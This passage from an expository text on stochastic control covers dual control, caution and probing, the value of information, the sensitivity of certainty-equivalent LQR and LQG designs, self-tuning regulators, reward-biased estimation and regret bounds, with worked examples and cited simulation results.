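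Whittle (1994) argued that versions of the principle hold beyond linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, applies the idea to linear systems with constraints and non-quadratic convex costs. The controller first looks for the disturbances that maximize the cost minus a penalty for improbability, then plans as if those disturbances were certain. The penalty can reflect any noise distribution with suitably thin tails, and it excludes impossible disturbances.

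Outside the linear-quadratic case, the resulting plan is not generally optimal, but its adjusted cost gives a lower bound on what any policy could achieve. This bound is at least as high as the one from planning with mean disturbances. For a risk-averse controller, finding the worst surprises exactly is computationally hard, so Moehle uses an approximate search, which still gives a valid bound. In a simulation of a battery supplying an uncertain load, the method reduced the risk of a very bad outcome compared with ordinary certainty-equivalent control, with a negligible effect on average cost.

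## Acting to gain information for later decisions

The shop with the unreliable supplier had no reason to experiment, because the delivered share b changed every week. If b is unknown but constant, every delivery provides evidence about it, and a larger order provides better evidence. A cautious order then lowers this week's risk but leaves the shop knowing less about b next week.

In papers published from 1960 on, Feldbaum used the term dual control for control that takes this dual effect into account. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain that adaptive control considers only past observations, while dual control also considers future ones. Probing means changing the control to obtain information for later decisions.

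### What a policy anticipates

One can order policies by how much they take into account:

- An open-loop plan fixes all controls in advance and uses no measurements.
- A replanning controller measures the state and plans again each period, but each plan assumes that no further measurements will arrive.
- A passively learning controller also updates its estimates of unknown parameters. It uses whatever the data happen to reveal, but never chooses a control for that purpose.
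- A closed-loop policy takes into account which measurements it will make later, how accurate they will be and how its present control affects them.

Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, grouped replanning and passive learning under the term "feedback" and reserved "closed-loop" for policies that anticipate future measurements. Other authors used the two terms interchangeably. Certainty-equivalent controllers are feedback policies in Tse's sense, as are cautious controllers that allow for the variance of b but assume it will never shrink. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, which have no dual effect, the best closed-loop policy is a feedback policy.

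### A tap without markings

Suppose the water in a shower is one degree too warm. Turning the unmarked tap by u changes the temperature by bu, where b is +1 or −1 with equal odds. The deviation from the desired temperature follows

x(k+1) = x(k) + b·u(k), with x(0) = 1,

and the cost is x(1)² + x(2)².

The mean of b is zero, so in the deterministic model the tap has no effect. The certainty-equivalent controller leaves it alone and pays 2. A cautious controller does the same. It calculates that the expected cost of two fixed turns is

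1 + u(0)² + 1 + (u(0) + u(1))²,

which is smallest when both are zero. Since neither controller ever touches the tap, neither learns which way it works, however long the shower lasts. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

If the controller first turns the tap by 0.01, the temperature deviation becomes 1.01 or 0.99, which reveals b, and the second turn can remove the deviation completely. The expected cost is 1.0001. A smaller nonzero first turn brings the expected cost closer to 1, but with no first turn it is 2, so there is no best control. Because of this jump at zero, a controller also cannot find the solution by making small adjustments to a plan that assumes no learning.

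Noise removes this oddity. Let a normally distributed disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation s change the temperature in each period. The first turn may now point to the wrong sign. After observing x(1), the controller's mean for b is

m = tanh( u(0)·(x(1) − 1)/s² ),

and the best second turn is −m·x(1). It leaves an expected squared deviation of x(1)²(1 − m²) + s². Averaging numerically over x(1) for s = 0.5 gives this table:

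| First turn | Chance that x(1) points to the wrong sign | Expected x(1)² | Expected x(2)² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| 0.25 | 31% | 1.31 | 1.21 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.50 | 0.77 | 2.27 |
| 0.61 | 11% | 1.62 | 0.61 | 2.24 |
| 0.75 | 7% | 1.81 | 0.47 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 2% | 2.25 | 0.32 | 2.57 |

A larger turn raises the cost in the first period and lowers it in the second. The best turn is about 0.61, which lowers the total cost by 19 per cent compared with doing nothing. With s = 0.1, a turn of only 0.25 cuts the cost from 2.03 to 1.10. With s = 1, the best turn is 0.75, but it only cuts the cost from 5.00 to 4.62.

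Turning the tap by −0.61 is just as good, so the cost curve has two minima with a hump at zero. Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, found curves of this shape in a scalar problem with an unknown control effect. If the problem is not symmetric, a search that starts in the wrong place can settle on the worse minimum.

### Beliefs as the state

Dynamic programming handles learning without any new principle if the state includes what the controller believes. Suppose b is normally distributed with mean m and variance p, the controller observes x exactly, and the disturbance has variance s². After control u and next state x⁺, the belief becomes

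p⁺ = p·s²/(s² + pu²),

m⁺ = m + pu·(x⁺ − x − mu)/(s² + pu²).

The value function then satisfies

V(k, x, m, p) = min over u of E( g(x, u) + V(k+1, x⁺, m⁺, p⁺) ).

A larger control lowers p⁺. The equation contains no separate reward for information, so this lower variance matters only to the extent that it reduces later costs.

The equation is hard to solve. If only the final deviation is penalised, the last decision follows Brainard's cautious rule and leaves an expected cost of x²·p/(m² + p), apart from noise. Choosing the decision before it requires averaging this ratio over the possible values of x⁺ and m⁺. Klenske and Hennig point out, for a very similar problem, that this average has no closed form even with only two decisions. Each earlier decision adds another minimisation and another average.

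The belief also has many components. Even if it is a normal distribution, describing it for a system with three state variables and six unknown parameters takes nine means and 45 variances and covariances. A table with ten values for each of these 54 numbers would have 10^54 entries. With noisy measurements, the exact belief isn't normal, because the parameters multiply the state, and in general no list of fixed length can describe it exactly.

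Problems with finitely many states are easier to describe. Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, written in 2002, notes that their value function consists of linear pieces over the space of state probabilities. However, the number of pieces generally grows exponentially with the horizon.

A recent result covers one family of problems with an infinite horizon. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study the model from the section on partial observation in which the controller observes y = θu + v, but allow several unknown parameters. Costs may grow quadratically without limit, which defeats the usual convergence proofs. Their proof instead uses the quantity

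1 + |m|² + trace(P),

where m and P are the mean and covariance of θ. This is one plus the expected value of |θ|², and learning cannot change it on average. They show that the dynamic programming equation therefore has exactly one solution among functions that grow no faster than this quantity. Applying the equation repeatedly shrinks the error by at least the discount factor each time.

One analysis avoids technical difficulties by replacing the unpredictable part of each measurement, which is Gaussian, with a random variable that takes countably many values and has the same mean and variance. How closely the resulting policy matches the policy for the Gaussian case is still an open question.

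In one example, there is one unknown parameter, the surprise can take two values, and each period costs (u − m)² + m² + 2p. A controller that ignored learning would choose u = m. The optimal control is almost the same when p is small, because there is already enough information, or when m is far from zero, because u = m will supply it. When m is near zero and p is large, the optimal control is larger in magnitude than m. Solving even this small problem took a grid of 9,801 beliefs and 401 possible controls, or almost four million evaluations per pass.

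### Three parts of the expected cost

In the early 1970s Edison Tse and Yaakov Bar-Shalom developed an approximation that keeps the anticipation of learning but avoids tabulating beliefs. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, give the derivation. The unknown parameters join the state, and the controller evaluates a candidate control u(k) as follows:

1. It predicts the mean of the next state and computes a deterministic plan from there, which gives a nominal path.
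2. It expands the future cost to second order around that path, much as one would approximate a curve by a parabola.
3. It predicts how accurate its estimates will be at each later point on the path. The predicted accuracy depends on u(k), though the values of the future measurements are still unknown.
4. It adds up the expected cost, including the effect of later corrections.

A search repeats these steps for different values of u(k). The controller applies the best one, makes a new measurement and starts again.

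The sum has three parts. The deterministic part is the cost of the control and of the nominal path. In the notation of the earlier sections, the other two are

caution: trace(P(k+1)·M(k+1)) + the sum over j > k of trace(P(j+1)·W),

probing: the sum over j > k of trace(L(j)'S(j)L(j)·Σ(j)).

Here M(k+1) is the prediction uncertainty, W is the disturbance covariance, and Σ(j) is the uncertainty that remains when the controller makes decision j. The matrices P, L and S come from the expansion around the nominal path.

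The caution part, which includes Brainard's term v·u², contains uncertainty that will affect the system before the controller can respond. The probing part has the same form as the estimation-error term in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, where that term was constant. When the parameters are unknown, a more informative control reduces Σ(j), and the matrix L'SL approximately measures the value of this reduction.

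Bar-Shalom later compared the deterministic, caution and probing parts of the expected cost to judge, before running long simulations, whether a sophisticated controller is worthwhile. In a guidance problem with six unknown parameters, the probing part made up about 80 per cent of the expected cost. In a three-variable model of the US economy with five uncertain parameters, caution dominated and probing was negligible. In a more detailed model from the same data, with eleven variables and three unknown parameters, the deterministic part dominated and the first control was close to the certainty-equivalent one. The classification therefore depends on the model and its assumed uncertainty, so two models of the same economy can fall into different classes.

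### What simulations found in the 1970s

Tse tested the method on a system with three state variables, six unknown parameters and noisy measurements of one variable. The controller had 20 steps to bring that variable to 20, and the objective penalized only control effort along the way. In a harder version, the other two variables also had to end at zero. Each average comes from 20 runs, with the same set of noise sequences used for every controller.

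| Target | Cost | Known parameters | Certainty equivalence | Dual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | Average | 6 | 114 | 14 |
| | Worst run | 20 | 458 | 53 |
| All three variables | Average | 15 | 104 | 28 |
| | Worst run | 35 | 445 | 62 |

The dual controller used larger controls early, when mistakes did little harm. Surprisingly, the certainty-equivalent controller did better on the harder task than on the easier one. Tse explains that the harder target forced this controller to use more control from about the twelfth step, so it accidentally learned more.

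The test that produced these large gains favors a controller that learns. All runs used the same true parameters, each between 1.3 and 2.8 standard deviations from its initial estimate. Parameters drawn from the assumed distribution would usually have been closer to their estimates, and certainty equivalence would have lost less. The learning controller took 45 seconds of computation per run on a mainframe, compared with 6 seconds for certainty equivalence, and Tse recommended it mainly for decisions hours or days apart.

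Bar-Shalom and Tse ran a stricter comparison on a smaller problem,

x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + b·u(k) + 3.5 + w(k),

with x(0) = 0, two decisions and a normally distributed b of variance 0.5, drawn afresh for each run. They estimated the cost of each first control from 10,000 runs and searched for the best one. Two of their seven cases differ only in the mean of b:

| Controller | First control, mean −0.5 | Cost | First control, mean 0 | Cost |
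|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 5.30 | 17.18 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Cautious replanning | 2.69 | 12.53 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Dual approximation | 2.00 | 12.65 | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Best | 2.46 | 12.50 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

When the mean is zero, the problem resembles the tap example. The certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers do nothing, and probing reduces the cost by more than a fifth. When the mean is −0.5, the controller has to act anyway to counter the constant push of 3.5, and it learns about b by doing so. Most of the gain then comes from caution. In all six cases with a nonzero mean, cautious replanning did slightly better than the dual approximation, which requires far more computation.

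Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, varied how much the final decision mattered in a problem where the state should stay at zero for nine periods and then reach a target in the tenth. Three coefficients are unknown, and the controller starts with only five observations. Norman used a version of the dual method that requires less computation and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Final target | Known coefficients | Certainty equivalence | Cautious replanning | Dual control |
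|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 17.4 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 5.65 | 32.0 | 46.5 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 54 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 |

With a target of zero, the last decision is no more demanding than the others, and probing brings no benefit. With a distant target, a wrong estimate of the control's effect causes a very large final error, so using some control effort to experiment beforehand prevents many times more loss than it causes. For the two middle targets, cautious replanning lost less to overreaction than certainty equivalence did, but it also learned less and performed worse overall.

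Norman also found a problem in which dual control did worse than cautious replanning. The target was 10, and both the control's effect and the share of the state that carries over were 1. Over 300 runs, the average cost was 20.5 for dual control and 15.9 for cautious replanning. The dual controller probed too hard when its first estimate of the control's effect was close to zero, because it used that estimate to calculate the cost of probing. In one run it estimated an effect of 0.157 and chose a control of −8.1 as an experiment. Since the true effect was 1, this pushed the state to −8.4, and the run had a cost of 47.7 instead of 12.4.

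### When information is not worth its price

The value of a piece of information is the expected cost of deciding without it minus the expected cost of deciding with it, excluding the cost of obtaining it. This value is never negative for a controller that uses the information optimally. It is zero if the same control would be best whatever the information turned out to be.

Kreidl's machine example shows both the value of acting to gain information and the limits of that value. A working machine fails in any period with probability 0.2 and then stays broken until repaired. Running a broken machine costs 10 a period, and a repair costs 5. A built-in sensor is right 70 per cent of the time. The operator can also pay 1 for a diagnostic test that makes the next reading 90 per cent reliable.

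In the last period the test is worthless, since its result arrives after the final decision. With two periods left, its value depends on the probability that the machine will be broken in the next period. If this probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, the more accurate reading saves exactly 1, so the test only breaks even. Below 0.1, the operator would not repair the machine even after a bad reading, and above 0.9, the operator would repair it even after a good one. In both cases the test is again worthless, although it would make the operator better informed.

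When the choice of sensor has no effect on the state, the value of a measurement also depends on its timing. In the two-week paint problem with inaccurate counts, an exact count would have saved 1.94 in week 0, 1.00 in week 1, and nothing at the end.

Probing is also wasteful when ordinary operation provides enough information. If a factory has to counter large disturbances every day, it already uses large controls whose effects can be observed, so an experiment adds little. In Norman's example with strong carry-over, an experiment also disturbs later periods, so it does more harm as well as being less useful. Finally, a system may be so noisy that only an unreasonably large control would provide any useful information.

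### Newer approaches to exploration

Klenske and Hennig introduced Tse and Bar-Shalom's method to machine-learning researchers and extended it to nonlinear models, including small neural networks. They compared it with a common shortcut, which adds a bonus for reducing uncertainty to the certainty-equivalent cost. In one experiment, a cart on an uneven track had to stay in place for the first few steps, could then move without penalty, and finally had to follow a path precisely. Their dual controller waited for the penalty-free period before it explored. The controller with the bonus explored from the start, since its bonus did not depend on the later phases of the task.

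Over 50 runs, the dual controller's average cost was 1.96, compared with 2.49 for certainty equivalence, 2.64 for the bonus controller and 1.75 for a controller given the parameters. In three other experiments, the dual controller's advantage over certainty equivalence was small relative to the variation between runs. The bonus controller did worst in all four experiments. In one, its model allowed parameters to drift over time, and it kept returning to re-estimate a parameter that it no longer needed. Its average cost was 84.9, compared with 1.62 for the dual controller.

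Formulas that seem to reward learning automatically need to be interpreted carefully. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) describes a controller that steers a system towards an unknown best operating point. The paper splits the expected squared distance between the next output and that point into two parts. The exploitation part is the distance from the output to the next estimate of the point, and the exploration part is the remaining error of the estimate.

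A more informative control reduces the exploration part. But it also makes the next measurement move the estimate more, which raises the exploitation part when the controller averages exactly over that measurement. The two effects cancel exactly, as they did in the neutral case λ = 1 in the section on partial observation. The system produces the next output before the controller can use the new information, so exact calculation gives no reason to probe for that output alone. The objective favors probing only if the controller looks further ahead or treats the next estimate as fixed, which amounts to adding a bonus for information.

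For robots, an experiment may also be dangerous. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) criticises weighted bonuses because they give no principled way to decide when to explore. Its planner explores only if it can prove that the trajectory is safe, that the exploration is beneficial and that the total cost stays within a set budget. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) extends this framework. A budget protects the task from excessive experiments like the one in Norman's example, provided that the cost calculation allows for the whole range of possible parameters. Someone still has to set the budget, and the best size depends on the value of the information.

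Other researchers assign no probabilities to the unknown parameters and guard against the worst case. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) derives an explicit formula for the optimal cost when the sign of the control's effect is unknown, as with the tap. The controller relies on the data so far if they are informative enough, and otherwise adds a random component to its control.

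In the tap example, randomness can help. If the controller turns the tap by a fixed amount u, the squared deviation is (1 + |u|)² for the worst possible sign of b. If it tosses a coin to choose between u and −u, the average squared deviation is 1 + u² for either sign, and the temperature still provides evidence about b. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) extends the explicit solution for single-input systems from an unknown sign to a bounded set of possible systems. Rantzer concentrates on uncertainty about the matrix B because a controller has to act to learn what its actions do, whereas it can learn how a system develops by itself by watching.

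## Controllers designed from an estimated model

Most engineers collect data, fit a model, and compute the controller that would be optimal if the fitted values were exact, rather than planning their experiments by dynamic programming. This raises the questions of how much errors in the model degrade performance, and whether data collected while the controller runs will correct them.

### The cost of a small parameter error

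Take a system in which every deviation doubles each week unless someone corrects it:

x(k+1) = 2x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k).

The disturbance w has variance 1 and the weekly cost is x² + u². An engineer has estimated b as 1, for which the best gain is 1.62, so the controller applies u = −1.62x whatever b really is. The table gives long-run average weekly costs. Its last column is for a stronger gain, discussed below.

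| True b | Controller that knows b | Designed for b = 1 (gain 1.62) | Gain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| 0.95 | 4.57 | 4.60 | 5.05 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 5.14 | 5.21 |
| 0.8 | 5.95 | 7.20 | 5.95 |
| 0.6 | 9.62 | no limit | 13.9 |

An error of 0.05 in b adds about 0.04 to the weekly cost, and an error of 0.1 adds 0.18, almost five times as much. If the true value of b is 0.6, the correction is too weak, so deviations grow by 3 per cent a week and the cost grows without limit.

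Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that this pattern is general. If the estimates of A and B are each within ε of the truth, and ε is small enough, the extra average cost is at most a constant times ε². Their proof follows the error through the design. An error of size ε in A and B changes the solution P of the Riccati equation by an amount of order ε, and this changes the gain by an amount of the same order. By the completed-square formula for linear-quadratic problems, using a gain L̂ instead of the optimal L adds

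trace( X·(L̂ − L)'(R + B'PB)(L̂ − L) )

to the average weekly cost, where X is the long-run covariance matrix of the state under L̂. The gain error enters twice, so the loss is of order ε². With N observations, ε typically shrinks like 1/√N and the loss like 1/N, so four times as much data cuts the loss to about a quarter.

The condition on ε is needed because X also depends on L̂, and X grows without limit as the gain approaches the edge of stability, as in the bottom row of the table. Mania and colleagues show that no single threshold on ε works for all systems. For example, suppose x(k+1) = x(k) + b·u(k), where the true b is 0.01 and the estimate is zero. The error is only 0.01, but the control has no effect in the estimated model, so the Riccati equation has no solution.

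The constants in such theorems are of little use for estimating the loss. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) gives a simpler bound, with a constant of 142 times the eighth power of the largest eigenvalue of P. In the example, this bounds the loss by about 15 million times the squared error in b, while the actual loss for small errors is about 13 times that squared error. An engineer who needs a usable figure has to compute the cost for a range of models that fit the data, as in the table.

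### Paying for protection

A robust controller is designed to work acceptably for every model near the estimate. If b could be anything from 0.6 to 1.4, the constant gain with the lowest worst-case cost is 2. If the estimate is exactly right, its cost is 18 per cent higher than that of the certainty-equivalent gain, but it keeps the system stable over the whole range. Brainard's rule called for a weaker response to uncertainty, but this system needs a stronger one because the greater danger is a control too weak to stop deviations from growing.

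Mania and colleagues compared certainty equivalence with a robust method that Dean and colleagues had proposed earlier. The guaranteed loss of the robust method is proportional to ε instead of ε², but the guarantee holds for much larger errors. For the example, the robust theorem covers errors up to about 0.05, while the theorem of Mania and colleagues requires errors below 0.00004. (In fact, the certainty-equivalent gain stabilises the system for any b between 0.62 and 1.85.)

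Comparing two upper bounds does not settle which method is better, since either bound may be loose. But simulations by Dean and colleagues showed the same pattern, with the robust controller doing better when errors were moderate and the certainty-equivalent controller doing better when they were small. One of their robust procedures required only that the controller stabilise every plausible model. With enough data, this requirement no longer restricted the choice, so the procedure in effect returned the certainty-equivalent controller.

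### Doyle's example

When the controller has to estimate the state, its tolerance for error in the assumed effect of the control can be almost zero. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that optimal linear-quadratic-Gaussian controllers have no guaranteed minimum tolerance for such errors.

Doyle's counterexample runs in continuous time and has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,

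dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w,

y = x₁ + v.

The same disturbance w, with intensity σ, enters both equations, and the measurement noise v has intensity 1. The cost rate is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The designer assumes that the control gain m is 1. The optimal control is then u = −f·(x̂₁ + x̂₂) with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the Kalman filter corrects both estimates by d times the innovation, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

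Suppose that q = σ = 1. If the controller could see the state, the system would be stable for every true m above 0.47. With the filter, it is stable only if m lies between 0.92 and 1.056. Stability always requires

m < 1 + 1/(d·f),

and since d and f are both greater than 4, no choice of q and σ allows m to exceed its assumed value by more than 6.25 per cent. With q = σ = 1,000, an excess of 0.1 per cent is enough to make the system unstable.

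The optimality proof assumes that the controller can subtract the effect of its own past controls exactly, so it gives no protection when m is not 1. The filter then subtracts the wrong amount, which adds an error of (m − 1)·u to the state estimate. That estimate determines the next control, which creates a new error. The assumed model has no such loop, because all of its prediction errors come from noise that is independent of the control. The expected cost is calculated only for m = 1, so minimizing it can remove almost all tolerance to other values of m in return for a slightly lower cost at m = 1.

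At the time, engineers often lowered the penalty on control effort or assumed stronger disturbances to make a design less sensitive to errors. Doyle pointed out that both changes make the design in this example more sensitive. He suggested adding fictitious noise of a suitable kind when designing the filter. In the example, it helps to assume that the disturbance enters only the second equation, where the control enters. Raising the assumed intensity from 1 to a million widens the stable range for m from between 0.91 and 1.08 to between 0.52 and 6.05. The resulting filter is no longer optimal for the actual noise.

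Mania and colleagues extended their result to linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, where the loss is again of order ε². This is compatible with Doyle's example because the result holds only when ε is below a threshold that depends on the system and may be tiny. A robust design is therefore better when the plausible errors are about as large as those the certainty-equivalent design can tolerate. It is also safer when the model leaves something out, such as a delay or gradual wear, because fitting the same model to more data will not remove that error.

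### Self-tuning regulators

A controller can also keep refitting its model while it runs. In 1973 Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark analysed self-tuning regulators, which update a least-squares estimate in every period and then apply the control that would be best if the estimate were exact. These regulators were attractive because they avoided separate plant experiments. Åström reported that controllers based on such experiments performed as predicted, but that the experiments took a long time and required skilled staff.

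These regulators can find the right control even when they fit the wrong model. Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, demonstrated this with a system that has one state variable. In terms of the paint shop, suppose that orders are free and that half of each surprise e recurs the following week:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + e(k+1) + 0.5e(k).

The best rule is u = −1.5x, because a surplus that arose this week will grow by half if the shop does nothing. The regulator fits the model x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + error, which does not include the correlation between errors over time, and orders u = −âx, where â is its estimate of a. This correlation biases the estimate, so â approaches 1.5 instead of the true value of 1, and 1.5 is exactly the gain the shop needs.

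Least squares sets â so that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with x(k). Under the rule u = −âx, the predicted stock is always zero, so the prediction error is next week's stock. Once the estimate has settled, consecutive stock levels must therefore be uncorrelated. Only â = 1.5 and â = 3 satisfy this condition algebraically, and with â = 3 the stock would swing ever more widely. So if the estimate settles at a value that keeps the stock stable, that value is 1.5. In Åström's simulation of a similar system, the regulator's gain was close to optimal after 50 steps.

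The argument assumes that the estimate converges. Lennart Ljung and Wittenmark proved that a regulator of this type keeps the system stable if, among other things, the designer knows the time delay and the coefficient of the control. Ljung also constructed cases in which the estimates never converge. In 1981 Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines proved for several related algorithms that the long-run average squared tracking error is optimal, and in 1985 Becker, Kumar and Wei proved that the parameter estimates and the regulator converge (Praly, Lin and Kumar, 1989).

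By 1975 self-tuning regulators had controlled paper machines, an ore crusher and a heat exchanger, and one had steered a supertanker for more than a year. The simplest version took no more than 30 lines of code. Engineers still had to choose the number of parameters, the sampling rate and how quickly to discount old data. According to Åström, the most common mistake was to use a self-tuner with a control design that would not have worked even with known parameters.

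An important reason for this success is that the cost function does not penalize control effort. Without this penalty, the lowest achievable output variance is the variance of the new, unpredictable noise at each step, whatever the other coefficients are. Every candidate model therefore predicts the same optimal cost, so a regulator that performs as its model predicts is performing optimally. When control effort is penalized, the optimal cost differs between models, and a controller can perform exactly as its model predicts but still do badly.

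### How learning can stall

A working machine fails with probability 0.2 each day. When it is broken, the operator tries one of two repairs each day. Repair A succeeds with probability 0.5. Repair B succeeds with probability 0.8, but the operator knows only that this probability is either 0.3 or 0.8.

The operator tries B first and always acts on the estimate that makes the record most likely. If the first attempt fails, the estimate is 0.3, because a failure has probability 0.7 under that value and 0.2 under the alternative. The operator then switches to A, and since further attempts with A reveal nothing about B, the estimate never changes. The machine is then broken on 29 per cent of days, compared with 20 per cent if the operator used B. The probability that the operator gets stuck with A, at the first failure or a later one, is about 41 per cent.

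The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the true value were 0.3 and the estimate 0.8, the operator would keep using B, and B's failures would soon lower the estimate.

For Markov chains with a finite number of candidate parameters, Borkar and Varaiya proved in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I* (1979) that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to a parameter that predicts the correct transition probabilities for the controls the controller ends up using. That parameter may be wrong about all other controls. Petr Mandl had shown in 1974 that the estimate converges to the truth if any two candidate models differ in their predictions for every state and every control. This condition is very restrictive. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that even a repeated choice between two options with unknown rewards violates it.

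Linear-quadratic control has the same difficulty. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) explains that once the gain settles at some L̂, the data identify only A − BL̂, which describes how the state moves under that gain. Suppose the paint shop, with A = B = 1 and all cost weights equal to 1, considers only the true model and a false one in which 76 per cent of the stock carries over and 20 per cent of each order arrives. The best gain for the false model is 0.3, and with that gain both models predict that 70 per cent of a deviation remains the next week.

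If early data happen to favour the false model strongly enough, the shop may use the gain of 0.3 forever. Its average cost is then 2.14 times the variance of the surprises, about a third more than the 1.62 times it would be with the best gain. The shop sees nothing unusual in its records because the false model predicts the same average cost that the shop observes.

A stalled estimate errs in a predictable direction. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, give the reasoning. The controller uses the gain that is optimal for the estimated model, so the predicted cost is that model's optimal cost. The actual cost is equal to the predicted one, because the true system behaves in the same way under this gain. And the actual cost cannot be lower than the true system's optimal cost. Hence

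optimal cost of the estimated model ≥ optimal cost of the true system.

A controller can therefore remain too pessimistic about what is achievable, but not too optimistic.

The bound of Bozkurt and colleagues for imperfectly observed states shows why such a loss accumulates. One can treat the unknown success rate of B as a hidden part of the state. If 0.3 and 0.8 were equally likely at the start, then after one failure 0.8 still has a probability of 22 per cent, so the estimate 0.3 has an expected error of 0.11. This error never shrinks while the operator uses only A, so the bound rises at least in proportion to the number of days.

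### Added noise and optimistic estimates

The simplest remedy is to add a small random amount, called dither, to each control. In the paint shop, random changes to the orders would break the fixed relation between orders and stock, so the shop could estimate separately how much stock carries over and how much of an order arrives. Campi and Kumar also mention occasionally interrupting the feedback. Either disturbance has to be small or rare enough not to add noticeably to the long-run average cost.

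P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed a different remedy in 1982. Since a stalled estimate errs towards models with a high optimal cost, they added a term that favours models with a low one. For linear-quadratic control, Campi and Kumar choose the estimates of A and B that minimise

the sum of squared prediction errors + μ(t)·J(A, B),

where J is the optimal average cost of the model and μ(t) is a weight that depends on the time t. The controller still treats the resulting estimate as exact. Only the estimation has changed.

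The weight μ(t) has to grow without limit, but slowly. In the machine example, one failed repair gives the pessimistic value an advantage of log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 in log-likelihood. If J is the share of days the machine is broken, the optimistic value lowers J by 8.6 percentage points. The biased estimate therefore switches back to 0.8 once μ exceeds about 15, and the operator tries B again. If B works well, successful repairs soon justify using it even without the bias. If B is poor, further failures add to the evidence against it, and a slowly growing μ takes longer each time to outweigh that evidence.

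If the weight μ(t) grew too quickly, the estimate would depend on which model had the lowest cost and not on the data. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Kumar, 2020) gives the original requirement that μ(t) grow without limit, but more slowly than t. Campi and Kumar require μ(t) to grow more slowly than log t, and prove that their controller then achieves the optimal long-run average cost.

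The proof had been easier for a finite set of candidate models. The squared errors of a given false model can be lower than those of the true model by only a limited amount, which a growing bias eventually outweighs. With infinitely many candidates, there may be no single limit that holds for all of them. Campi and Kumar therefore compare the candidates with an artificial model that agrees with the least-squares estimate where the data are informative and with the true model elsewhere. The analysis requires the true parameters to lie in a known bounded set and excludes a set of parameter values with zero volume.

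Finding the biased estimate is often harder than adding noise. Each candidate model has its own optimal cost J, so the search requires solving a control problem for every candidate tried, and the objective may have several local minima.

### Regret and the square-root rate

An optimal long-run average still allows a large total loss while the controller learns. Researchers measure this loss by regret, which over T weeks is

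regret(T) = the total cost incurred − T·J*,

where J* is the lowest average cost achievable with known parameters. If learning stalls, regret grows in proportion to T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per week approaches zero.

For linear-quadratic control, the quadratic result of Mania and colleagues shows how much noise to add. Suppose the controller adds noise of variance v to its controls. Leaving out constants, this costs vT over T weeks. The noise makes the parameters identifiable, with a squared error of about 1/(vT), so acting on the estimates costs about 1/(vT) a week, or 1/v in total. The sum

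vT + 1/v

is smallest at v = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. In practice, the controller does not need to fix T in advance, because it can reduce the variance over time in proportion to 1/√t.

Dean and colleagues had earlier combined noise with their robust design, for which the upper bound on the loss is proportional to the estimation error rather than its square. The same balance gives a regret of order T^(2/3). For 10,000 weeks, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464, though the regret also depends on the constants multiplying these terms.

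Simchowitz and Foster proved that no other method of exploration can make regret grow more slowly than √T in general. Their argument uses models that are indistinguishable under a given gain. Under u = −Lx, the models (A, B) and (A + DL, B + D) give the same behaviour for any matrix D, because the added terms DLx and −DLx cancel.

For one state variable, suppose D is a number δ and L is optimal for the first model. The best gain for the second model generally differs from L by an amount of order δ, so using L there for T weeks adds a loss of about Tδ². The controller can tell the models apart only by deviating from u = −Lx, and a deviation of z changes the difference between their predictions by δz. With noise of variance 1, the squared deviations must add up to about 1/δ², which adds a loss of the same order. Whatever the controller does, it therefore loses at least about the smaller of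 Tδ² and 1/δ² on one of the two models. Both quantities equal √T when δ = T^(−1/4), so over 10,000 weeks this unavoidable loss is largest for models that differ by about 0.1.

This ruled out a regret that grows only like a power of log T. Other researchers had conjectured that such a rate was possible, because it is for many simpler learning problems with similarly curved costs. Simchowitz and Foster also found how regret depends on the size of the system. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the system, it grows like

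√(n·p²·T)

for n state variables and p controls, and certainty equivalence with added noise achieves this rate. Doubling the number of controls roughly doubles the regret, while doubling the number of state variables raises it by about 40 per cent. The method re-estimates the parameters after periods of doubling length. Ordinary disturbances reveal the combination A − BL quickly, so the added noise is needed only for what they do not reveal.

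A controller can achieve low regret without correct parameter estimates. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) shows that good control guarantees consistent estimates only if A has full rank. For example, if x(k+1) = b·u(k) + w(k), then A = 0 and the best control is always zero, whatever the value of b.

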